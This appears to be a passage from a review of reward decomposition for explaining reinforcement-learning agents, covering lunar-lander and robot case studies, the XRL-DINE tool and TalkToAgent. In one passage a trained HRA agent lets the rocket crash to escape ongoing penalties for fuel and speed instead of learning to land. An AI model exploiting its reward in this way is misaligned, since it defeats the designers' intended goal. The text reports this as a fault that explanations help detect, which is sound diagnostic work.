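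The finding is less worrying than it sounds, because an RDX contains only differences between two actions. Suppose the rocket will land safely in 20 moves if it fires the engine and in 21 if it doesn't. With the discount factor of 0.99, the landing bonus is worth about 82 if it fires and 81 if it doesn't. The RDX for firing shows less than +1 for landing, and a shaping reward of 2 would outweigh it. The agent could expect a large bonus from landing and still have nothing about landing in its explanation, because both actions lead to a landing. A better test would be to set the weights of the shaping channels to zero in the trained agent and see whether it still lands.

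The agent trained with HRA never learned to land and let the rocket crash. Its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The researchers interpret this as ending the episode quickly to escape further penalties, and attribute it to HRA optimising each channel separately.

The HRA agent also learned large positive component values for some channels that can only give negative rewards, such as the penalty for high speed. The team traced this to Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight in the network. Early in training, Adam's steps can push some of these values slightly above zero. The agent then uses them as targets for further learning, and the error can grow. The researchers would probably not have noticed the error if they had seen only a single total for each action, since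 a total can be positive for legitimate reasons.

Finding faults in agents is the clearest practical benefit of reward decomposition so far. An expert who knows whether a component's value can be positive or negative can spot an error without knowing the correct value. MacGlashan and colleagues recommend component values to designers of actor-critic agents for the same purpose. These reports show that experts can find faults this way, but not how often they do or whether they would have found them as quickly by other means, because nobody gave the same agents to a second group without component values. The reports are also more likely to include successes than hours spent studying bar charts without finding a fault.

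### A tool for software engineers

Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) recruited outside experts for *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*. An adaptive system is software that changes its own configuration while it runs, such as a cloud service that adjusts to demand. Its developers have to write a reward function that balances often conflicting goals, and mistakes in that function are hard to find once a neural network has learned from it.

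A running system makes too many decisions for a developer to inspect the bars for each one, so XRL-DINE combines reward decomposition with a method for picking out moments that deserve attention, such as when the agent's choice seems uncertain. The tool shows the component values both raw and after subtracting, for each channel, the value of the action that is worst for that channel. The subtraction leaves no negative bars and makes the differences easier to see.

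In the Monster-Treasure state with the monster on the agent's left and the treasure on its right, the two forms look like this.

| | Treasure, raw | Monster, raw | Treasure, rescaled | Monster, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Up or down | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 | 2 |
| Left | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling doesn't change any RDX, because it subtracts the same amount from every action in a channel. But it can mislead readers about a single action. In the rescaled bars, the monster seems to be half the reason for moving right, although it is irrelevant to the choice between right and up. Metzger and colleagues still show the raw values because the conversion can lose information.

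In the study, 54 software engineers from universities and industry worked on tasks with the tool. The team measured how effectively and efficiently they worked, and how useful and easy to use they found the tool. These participants resemble the intended users much more closely than people recruited online to judge a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The team evaluated the tool as a whole, so the results can't separate the contribution of the reward bars from that of the other displays.

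### Robots that choose what to pick up

Explaining a robot's individual movements is seldom useful, because the same movement can serve different goals. If several objects lie to the left of its gripper, "move left" could be the start of reaching for any of them. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore made each action a complete operation, such as picking up whatever is at a chosen point in the camera image. For each reward channel, a network computes a value for every point. The robot adds the channels' values at each point and acts where the total is highest.

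The team tested this in two simulations. In one, a robot arm picks coloured cubes from a table that also holds bowls, with one reward channel for shape and one for colour. In the other, a drone looks for a landing site that is flat and not grey. With the reward split, the robot arm chose correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for an agent that learned from the total reward. Each kind of drone agent landed correctly in nine of its ten runs, with one choice per run. Splitting the reward did no obvious harm, though a test this small could miss a moderate loss.

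Lu and colleagues turn the component values into sentences for people who don't want to read charts. They either use templates or give ChatGPT the values with a description of the task. One of their examples compares three points in the image.

| Point | Object | Colour value | Shape value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A | Blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
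| B | Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

When asked why the robot preferred the chosen point to B, ChatGPT answered that the chosen point had a higher colour value, which made it the better choice even though B had a higher shape value. This reads the numbers correctly but could mislead someone about the objects. Both are cubes, and picking up either earns the full reward for shape, so the difference of 0.229 in shape value must come from something else, such as the chance of a successful grasp at that point, later rewards or an error in the network. Similarly, the chosen point has a higher shape value than A, although both are on blue cubes. Listeners can miss such problems when the explanation is fluent, because the word "shape" gives them no reason to think of grip.

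The team did not test the explanations with people. They consider the explanations reliable to a certain extent because the robots perform well, but an agent can play well with component values that don't describe its policy, as HRA did in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Letting a language model choose and explain

In the robot study, people designed the channels and ChatGPT only described the results. *TalkToAgent* leaves more to language models, which split the reward, choose an explanation method suited to the user's question, explain the resulting charts, and check and correct their own code.

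The researchers tested the system on a simulated industrial process with four connected water tanks. The agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the water in the two lower tanks at given levels. Because the pumps affect several tanks, correcting one level can temporarily disturb the other. When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve at such a moment, the chart and text indicated that the agent first reduced the error in the second tank and then both errors together.

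The reported accuracy is high, but it measures only the first step, choosing an explanation method for each question. With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right method for the 90 test questions 96.6 percent of the time when given only descriptions of the methods, and 97.5 percent when also given a few examples. The smallest model tested scored 85.0 and 88.7 percent. The researchers judged the explanations by inspecting examples, and they did not measure how often the language model splits a reward correctly. Their reward function was also easy to split because it was already a sum of three terms, one for each of the two water levels and one for abrupt changes in the pumps.

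Unlike ordinary reward decomposition, the system makes its forecasts by running the trained agent in a simulator and adding up the rewards of each type that follow. This works without retraining for agents that never learned separate component values. However, the chart then shows the simulator's predictions rather than the agent's own estimates. If the agent's network had learned to predict a reward that never comes, as HRA did with the gold in CliffWorld, the simulated rewards would be correct, but the explanation would not show the mistaken prediction behind the choice.
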